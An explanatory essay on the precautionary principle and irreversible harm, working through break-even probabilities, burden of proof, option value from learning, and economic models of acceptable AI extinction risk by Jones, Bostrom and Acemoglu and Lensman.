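# Precaution under Irreversibility: When Restraint Is Justified Before a Risk Is Proven

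## What irreversible harm changes about the demand for proof

People usually try new things and correct the mistakes afterwards. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for cases where later correction may not work. Under these rules, lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. The principle has appeared in international environmental agreements since the 1980s, and writers on nuclear power, gene editing and artificial intelligence have taken it up too. Supporters and critics disagree about how much it demands, especially about who has to prove what before a risky activity goes ahead.

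In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. As they near a canal, the bridge begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people aboard. Häggström takes it as obvious that the passenger should decline.

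The passenger can make two kinds of error. If they decline and the car would have landed safely, they have wasted five minutes. This is a false alarm, which means holding back something safe. If they agree and the car crashes, that is a missed danger, which means going ahead with something catastrophic. Declining is a form of restraint, which for a technology means not deploying it, delaying it or limiting it. Restraint need not be a permanent ban, just as the taxi can cross once the bridge comes down.

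At these odds, restraint is a false alarm 99 times in 100, yet declining is still the right choice every time, so a long record of false alarms does not by itself discredit a cautious rule. No one would ask the passenger to prove that the car will crash before declining. A 1% chance is far from proof, but it is enough here because declining loses only five minutes. With different losses the answer could change. It changes at the break-even probability, which is the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back have equal expected value.

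Real decisions are harder than the jump example. Häggström lists three differences between the jump and the release of a powerful AI model. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes are vastly larger on both sides, and the taxi driver, unlike the AI developer, asks the people at risk for permission. Häggström thinks all three strengthen the case for restraint. The lack of permission does, but the other two are less clear, since a false alarm would sacrifice more when the potential benefit is larger, and an unknown probability may be below 1% as well as above it.

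Statisticians call a false alarm a false positive, or type I error, and a missed danger a false negative, or type II error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, researchers in ordinary science guard mainly against false positives. They assume that no link exists between, say, a chemical and a disease until they have strong evidence of one. This convention keeps false claims out of the body of knowledge, but it also means that some real effects are overlooked for a while. Researchers can usually accept that delay because a later study can find what an earlier one missed. But a regulator who applies the same convention to a toxic substance leaves people exposed while the evidence builds up. This happened with asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time researchers had established the link with lung disease.

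### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo or compensate for afterwards at any realistic cost. The definition includes cost because everything is irreversible in a strict sense. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that time runs one way, so even an afternoon spent playing tennis is irreversible. Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum and asking what reversal would cost. People can restore a lost forest, sometimes at great expense, but they cannot bring back those whom air pollution has killed. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a disturbed system's state as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the period of interest. The same damage can therefore be reversible over geological time but irreversible over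 the lifetime of a town.

The most obvious irreversible harms are physically permanent, such as death and the extinction of a species. Other changes could be reversed in principle, but a society has built so much around them that reversal is impractical. The IPCC calls this lock-in, where past developments in infrastructure, technology, investment or institutions constrain what can happen next.

Harm also becomes irreversible when it removes the people who could have corrected the mistake. A crash at the bridge would kill everyone in the taxi, but investigators could still study the wreck and the bridge's owner could fit a barrier. If the whole city were aboard, nobody would be left to do either. Some disasters fall between these extremes, leaving many survivors but destroying the institutions needed for recovery.

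Irreversibility alone does not justify precaution; the harm must also be serious. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible, but nobody needs a special principle to prevent it. Restraint can also cause irreversible losses. If a government delays an oil project for five years, people who would have used the oil in those years never get it, and patients can die waiting for a delayed medicine just as they can die from a harmful one. Sunstein therefore speaks of "irreversibilities", in the plural. Anyone who argues for precaution has to show that the irreversible losses from going ahead are larger than those from holding back, or different in kind.

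### Who is left to learn and pay

Trial and error has made many technologies safer. A bridge falls, engineers find out why, and they build the next one better. This works only if people survive the error, understand it and get another try.

Häggström recalls that physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear detonation might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and, in a report dated 1946, judged ignition very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The first test had already taken place in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. But if the calculation had been wrong, a full-scale test would have revealed the mistake only by killing everyone who could have learned from it.

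Compensation also requires that the victim or an heir be alive to receive it, and that money be a fair substitute for what the victim lost. Sunstein doubts that it always is. People do not value a species, a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, even though none of these has infinite value. In a later article, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available remedies are inadequate.

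Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it, which requires a claimant, a defendant with enough money, a working court and evidence of who caused what. The prospect of paying also makes companies more careful in advance. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so once the damage would bankrupt it, liability for even greater damage gives it no further reason to be careful. If a disaster destroyed the courts, no court could make the company pay.

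Courts can already act on incomplete evidence to prevent irreparable harm. A preliminary injunction is an order that stops someone from acting before a trial has settled the facts. As Sunstein notes, courts grant one only if the plaintiff shows that serious and irreparable harm is likely without it. If money could put things right later, the plaintiff normally has to wait for the trial.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

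One of the two best-known statements of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The declaration also keeps older remedies alongside precaution. Principle 13 calls on states to develop law on liability and compensation for victims of pollution.

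In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. In their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they wrote that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", society should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The participants objected that existing law mostly cleaned up damage after it had happened and left victims with the difficult task of proving what had caused their injuries.

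Rio is the usual example of the weak form of the principle, and Wingspread of the strong form. Under the weak form, an official may not use uncertainty as a reason to wait, but may still decline to act for some other reason, such as cost, which the Rio wording expressly allows. The strong form requires the official to take precautions until the proponent has shown that the activity is safe. Accepting the weak form does not commit anyone to the strong one, because a person can believe that uncertainty never excuses inaction and also that those who fear an activity should produce the evidence against it.

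Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) defends the principle but sets out the critics' case as a dilemma. Critics call the weak form trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form incoherent because precautions carry their own risks, so the principle would forbid them too. Even Sunstein, a prominent critic, calls the weak form sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), giving Rio as the example. But the weak form is not trivial if regulators did wait for proof about asbestos while people fell ill, because a rule against delaying for lack of proof would have changed what they did.

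### Burden and standard of proof

Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, explains the Wingspread wording with the example of a company that wants to build a factory in an environmentally fragile area. Under a prove-danger-first test, the company may build unless someone, typically a regulator, shows that the factory is dangerous. Under a prove-safety-first test, the company must wait until someone, typically the company itself, shows that the factory is safe enough. Both tests lead to the same decision when the evidence is overwhelming in either direction. When the studies are few or contradictory, the company may build only under the prove-danger-first test.

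The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company with the burden has to show safety up to some threshold, and the threshold is a separate choice. Some critics have confused the burden with the standard, assuming that the company must prove safety with absolute certainty, which would halt all progress. The encyclopedia treats this as a misconception. The Wingspread participants assigned the burden but did not specify the standard.

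The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden. A regulator who has the burden but can block a factory on any credible sign of possible harm may stop a great many factories. If the company must prove safety first but a short consultant's report is enough, the rule may stop hardly any.

Häggström puts the burden on AI developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small, though not necessarily zero. Häggström would not object if the taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> probability of a fatal accident, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. Evidence alone cannot determine where to set the limit between that figure and 1%. Steel explains that deciding how much evidence of safety is enough involves a value judgement about how bad unnecessary regulation would be compared with harm to people or the environment. Irreversibility makes missing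 a danger worse and removes the chance to correct it later, so it supports asking for stronger evidence of safety, though how much stronger depends on the downsides of restraint.

Advanced AI raises the question because many experts fear irreversible failures, above all a loss of human control over AI systems and the use of AI to kill on a mass scale, and they disagree about how likely these are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. On average, they estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, without new safeguards, at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, while forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35%. The survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, whereas one tournament set the threshold at some 800 million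 deaths, so part of the survey's higher figure covers disasters from which the world could recover.

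## How unequal costs of error set the risk at which to stop

A short formula gives the break-even probability. Let B be the benefit of going ahead if the technology turns out to be safe, and let L be the loss if it turns out to be catastrophic, each compared with what would have happened under restraint. B is then the price of a false alarm, and L the price of a missed danger. If p is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead has a higher expected value than holding back only when

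(1 − p)B > pL

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability, p = B/(B + L). This is 1% if the loss is 99 times the benefit, and 0.1% if it is 999 times the benefit. When L is far larger than B, a loss ten times worse divides the tolerable risk by about ten.

Suppose that each person in the taxi has forty years left to live. That is about 4.2 million periods of five minutes, the time that the jump would save. If every minute counts the same, the jump is worth making only when the risk of a fatal crash is below about 1 in 4.2 million. The driver's 1% is about 42,000 times that limit. Even a passenger who doesn't value life this way has reason to decline a 1% risk if they think four deaths are more than 99 times as bad as arriving five minutes late.

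The formula has several limitations. It puts B and L on a single scale, which Sunstein doubts is always possible for lives and money. It uses only averages, so a 1% chance of losing a hundred lives weighs the same as losing one life for certain. It needs a value for p, which nobody may be able to supply for a new technology. It covers a single now-or-never choice, although waiting can bring information that changes p, and small risks add up over many releases. It also doesn't account for who gets the benefit and who suffers the loss.

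### How much evidence to demand

Because p depends on the evidence, the break-even probability also sets a standard of proof. If the break-even probability is 1%, a regulator needs enough evidence to be 99% confident that the technology is safe. If it is 50%, the regulator needs only to think the technology is more likely safe than not. The same evidence can therefore justify approving one product but not another.

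In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as classifying ambiguous data. She later rejected the proposal that scientists should report the probability and leave the consequences to whoever makes the decision, arguing that people hold everyone else responsible for thinking about the consequences of their errors.

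In Douglas's examples, emergency rooms admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. If a court thought a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then by the same arithmetic it should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeded 10/11, or about 91%.

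In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) turns this into a rule for public debate: the worse a possible failure, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. Price takes no position on how likely doomsday is, but objects that the editors dismissed a worry shared by leading researchers without anything like the evidence needed to show that the risk was negligible. If the editors were wrong, eight billion people could die, so Price thinks that people who set the worry aside need a far stronger case than people who raise it.

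The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows what happens when officials reverse that burden. The night before launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm and allowed time to check who was right.

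For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in ten million flights. This goes further than the rule itself. Even a tiny probability can justify looking into a risk, because doing so takes little effort, but stopping a technology means giving up its benefit, B, which Price does not estimate. One in ten million is the break-even probability only if the loss is about ten million times the benefit, and whether that holds for AI depends on how much benefit AI could bring.

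### Extinction risk against faster growth

The economist Charles Jones put numbers on the benefit in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024). He supposed that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, but might also kill everyone, and he asked how much of that risk a society should accept.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of running it adds 10% to what people consume and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure that Jones describes as made up. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times their annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of annual consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they can buy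 more with each year they are alive, and they value another year of life more highly relative to another rise in income. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the loss from the 1% risk then equals the 10% gain.

How soon the society reaches that point depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often measure this with γ (gamma). When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the society should stop. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of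 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

Even under log utility, the willingness to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk of 1%, which is an invented number. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the first year. That is more than the growth is worth, so the best choice is never to switch the AI on, and the tolerated risk falls to zero.

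Jones's other model is closer to the break-even formula. The society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
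|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The risks worth taking for infinite wealth in the middle column are small when γ is above 1 because well-being then has a ceiling, however much people consume. With γ at 2, Jones's figures put the average American at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth can add only 1, while extinction takes away 6. If living standards would otherwise stand still, the break-even probability of extinction is therefore 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. Jones's figure is half of that because ordinary growth would deliver about half of the gain anyway, once later years are discounted. Under log utility there is no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing, and so do many economists, who usually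 assume that γ is greater than 1.

The benefit of longer life is not capped in the same way, because someone with a comfortable income gains little from another television but a great deal from another decade. Jones points out that deaths prevented by better medicine and deaths caused by AI are in the same units. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy to 200 years, but people in Jones's model care less about later years, so the future becomes worth only about a third more. Risking the whole future for that gain breaks even when the probability of losing it is 25%. Higher consumption adds a little to the gain, so the figures in the last column stay above 25% however sharply the value of consumption falls off.

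For a society with γ at 2, a 10% risk of extinction is twice the tolerable risk if AI brings only growth, but well below the tolerable risk if AI also halves mortality. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in later work, found median estimates of existential risk near this level, at 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the tolerable risk. It pushes the tolerable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake, but can push it above 90% if AI halves mortality, because all those later generations would live longer too. The second result depends on the assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at today's level for ever, which is hard to believe over centuries. Jones also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer.

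### Paying to lower the risk

A society can also spend money to reduce p. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million in safety policy. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, but doubts that 4% was the ideal amount.

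Those sums assume that the spending works. Jones's central case more modestly assumes that the risk is 1% over the next decade, that no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. None of these figures includes the welfare of future generations.

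Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, typically because the risk was tiny or because spending barely reduced it. Jones chose the ranges instead of measuring them, and still listed the evidence on effectiveness among the open questions in slides for a July 2025 meeting. The calculation makes a strong case for spending if safety work is even moderately effective. Otherwise, spending does little or nothing to reduce p, and the choice is once again whether to go ahead.

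### Extinction risk against longer lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom was among the first to warn that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and he does not withdraw that warning in the paper. But he argues that people would also die because of restraint, since 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a heart patient, who might die at once from an operation but will die of the disease before long without it.

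Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect another 1,400 years. Measured in years of life, B is 1,360 and L is 40, so the break-even probability is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, B would be 20 and L would still be 40, so the break-even probability would drop to 33%. Bostrom also considers a life twice as good as today's, which raises the two probabilities to 98.6% and 66.7%.

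The same arithmetic made the taxi jump absurd at 1%, because the passengers would risk decades of life to gain only minutes. Bostrom's patients stand to gain centuries for the decades they risk. The 97% figure depends heavily on counting all those centuries at full value. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the flip would leave their average remaining life unchanged. Later versions of the model give less weight to distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the now-or-never cutoff from Bostrom's equations is about 44%.

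A surgeon can also wait for a safer technique, so Bostrom's next model asks when to launch. It assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed share each year. Waiting has a price, because about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay and never see the benefits. At first, when the risk is high, a year of research removes a lot of it and waiting is worth the price. As the risk shrinks, the same percentage cut removes less and less, and eventually the deaths outweigh it. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk declines, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

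(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The table combines that threshold with the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
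| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research cuts a 50% risk by only 1% a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so waiting is not worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by 99% a year, a few months remove most of it. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but still takes years. An early launch in the bottom row, where progress is fastest, therefore carries little risk, while one in the top row, where progress is slowest, can carry a risk as high as 69%.

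In the slow cases, changing the assumptions can overturn the basic result, although Bostrom says it does not. If a risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should launch at once under the basic model. With a 3% discount rate, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch at once. Engineers could in principle measure how fast the risk is falling, but they cannot determine by experiment how much a year of life in the 24th century is worth today.

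The model also assumes that nothing else will extend people's lives. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that other medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to enjoy it.

A more detailed version lets the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

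### Whose losses count

All of these figures count only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. During a delay, some people die waiting. Extinction would also prevent everyone who would have lived later from existing, so L is far larger on an impersonal view. Bostrom's earlier work concluded that, on such a view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the impersonal analysis for another time.

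Even a little concern for later generations can change the timing. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. On Bostrom's basic model, people now alive do best to launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%. If they waited 11 years instead, the risk would fall to about 6%, and their life expectancy would be only about a tenth lower. Anyone willing to give up a tenth of a very long expected life for humanity's future should prefer to wait. The loss would be uneven, however, because about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years.

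People alive today would also disagree with each other. By the same formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 80 years should want to wait until it is down to 10%, while someone with five years left should be ready to launch at 65%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. Jones similarly finds that poorer people are more willing than richer people to take risks for growth.

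Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees with Bostrom that any decision should consider both benefits and risks, but disputes what Bostrom's model counts as a benefit. Häggström argues that the model omits future generations, which many living people care about. It measures how long and how well people live, but most people also have wishes about what happens after their death. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and suggests that it roughly cancels out because the old care about the young and the young about the old. Häggström replies that this covers only people who already exist.

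Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the model's odds, and expects that most, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström cites no survey, and people's immediate answers to a strange question may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it. Still, anyone who wants to act on the 97% has to show that people's real preferences are closer to the model than their first reaction would suggest.

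Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, whereas the taxi driver asked the passengers before jumping. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but does not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. If Häggström is right, a favourable balance of B and L would not by itself justify going ahead, because people may refuse a gamble that is good for them on average.

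Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers in the online discussion of the paper. He would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out the parts one at a time. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. One reader predicted that others would quote the paper loosely as a case for speeding up, which Bostrom found plausible. Häggström sees the same danger and says Bostrom has to take responsibility for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

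Bostrom replied that a patient can want to know the odds of an operation and still make the final choice, and that working out the consequences of launching superintelligence does not settle who has the right to order the launch. This answers the charge that the model puts a planner in the patient's place, but the comparison with surgery still fails on the question of who decides. A heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only one life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of those who had refused. Restraint is not neutral either, since a majority that votes to wait also decides for the people who will die before the wait is over.

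## When waiting is worth it because something can be learned

Bostrom's heart patient gains by waiting because surgeons are making the operation safer. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the technology doesn't change, if people find out in the meantime whether it is dangerous.

Suppose a new technology has a 94% chance of being safe and a 6% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, deploying it immediately causes a one-time, irreversible loss of 20. A regulator can deploy it now, or wait one period and then decide.

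| Choice | Result if safe (94%) | Result if harmful (6%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 2 | −20 | 0.68 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its average value, 0.68, is positive. Waiting is still better if the regulator learns the truth, since it gives up an average benefit of 0.94 in the first period and avoids an average loss of 1.2. If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, the risk in the second period is still 6% and only one period of benefits is left. Deploying then would be worth −0.26, so the regulator would never deploy, and waiting would be worse than deploying now. Option value is the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open while information arrives. Here it is 0.94, the difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it.

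The prospect of learning lowers the level of risk that justifies waiting. If the choice is now or never, B is 2 and L is 20, so the break-even probability is 2/22, or 9.1%. If waiting one period will reveal the truth, going ahead now gains only that period's benefit, so B is 1 and the break-even probability falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. This lower figure doesn't depend on how long the technology would last. With 50 periods of benefits, the now-or-never cutoff would be 71%, but the regulator should still wait one period at any risk above 4.8%.

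Few studies are conclusive. Suppose a period of research would detect only some harmful technologies but would never flag a safe one as harmful. Waiting is then better than deploying now only if the research detects at least 78% of harmful technologies. Weaker research would reduce the danger too little to justify giving up a period's benefits.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out this kind of value for wild land. A planner who does not yet know how much people will come to value a valley as wilderness can build on it now or leave it alone. The planner can build on a preserved valley later but cannot restore a developed one, so only preservation lets the planner act on new information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. The economist Claude Henry published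 a similar result in the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise this work as showing that the prospect of learning favours delay in an all-or-nothing choice even when waiting has a cost. This holds even for a planner who does not dislike risk, like the regulator in the example, who looks only at averages.

Economists often call the value of waiting to learn "quasi-option value". According to OECD guidance, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Anyone who defends a delay on these grounds therefore has to explain what people will learn during it, and how.

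### When learning does not favour restraint

Restraint can itself be hard to undo. The OECD guidance points out that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, for example when the money is spent on equipment that serves only one purpose. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes the economist Charles Kolstad, who observes that a society cannot quickly reverse its investment in pollution-control equipment if it later learns that the pollution does little damage. In the two-period example, waiting beats deploying now by 0.26. If holding back causes an unrecoverable loss larger than that, such as the break-up of a specialised workforce, deploying now is better. If the workforce could never be brought together again, a one-period delay would amount to a permanent ban and have no option value.

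Expecting to learn more can also favour less restraint when the choice is how much of something to use. Gollier and colleagues consider a product that people enjoy now but that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much they have used in total. Greenhouse gases and asbestos work roughly like this. Gollier and colleagues ask whether a society that expects scientists to learn more about the toxicity should use more or less of the product today than a society that does not.

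A society that expects to learn has one reason to use more now and another to use less. It can put off sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, which favors using more. But it will also adjust its later use to what it learns, and will use a lot if the news is good. This makes its future exposure more variable, which is a reason to keep something in reserve now.

Larry Epstein's 1980 theorem gives a general test based on how the future benefit or harm from using a little more today varies with what people will later believe about the danger. Better information spreads those later beliefs further apart. If the spread lowers the average future value of extra use today, as it does when that value is a concave function of the beliefs, people should use less now. If the spread raises the average, as it does when the function is convex, they should use more.

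Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information justifies using less now if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier, and risk aversion measures how strongly they dislike risk. For the utility functions that Jones used, prudence is proportional to γ + 1 and risk aversion to γ, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Economists usually assume higher values. The same high γ that made Jones's society refuse a large risk of extinction therefore makes the society in Gollier and colleagues' model use more of a suspect product while it waits for better science. The results are compatible because Jones asked how much risk to accept, while Gollier and colleagues asked how the prospect of better information should change behaviour today.

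Narain and colleagues think economists have overstated the importance of such exceptions. They argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning can still favour restraint when the condition fails, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that learning favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. In the standard utility function, this reluctance corresponds to a high γ, so the exception may matter in practice. It matters less for releasing something that nobody could recall, because that decision is more like building on the valley than using a little more of a pollutant.

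### Learning as time passes

A technology like AI spreads through an economy over years, so a society can also choose how fast to adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, each sector that has switched suffers damage and tries to switch back, but some cannot.

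Let p be the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, and λ (lambda) the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive. As long as nothing happens, p changes at the rate

−λp(1 − p)

As long as no disaster occurs, p keeps falling. Acemoglu and Lensman start p at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser disasters. They set λ at 5%, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, p has fallen to 8.4%.

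If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > pλs × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]

O and N are the sector's outputs with the old and new technology, and they grow at yearly rates g₀ and g₁. ρ (rho) is the discount rate, s is the chance of being stuck after a disaster, and D is the yearly damage as a multiple of N. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, pλs is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The expression in brackets is what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new output.

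Acemoglu and Lensman set s at 50%, ρ at 4% and g₀ at 2%, and let D range from 1 to 5 across sectors. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, then in year 30 switching raises a sector's output by about 20% of O. The expected loss is about 18% of O if D is 2, so the sector should switch, but about 29% if D is 3, so it should wait. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as p falls and the new technology's lead over the old one grows. The table gives the share of sectors that should have switched under this formula, for the two growth rates Acemoglu and Lensman consider.

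| Years without a disaster | p | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Surprisingly, the better technology spreads more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as when AI that writes better also writes more convincing disinformation. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total.

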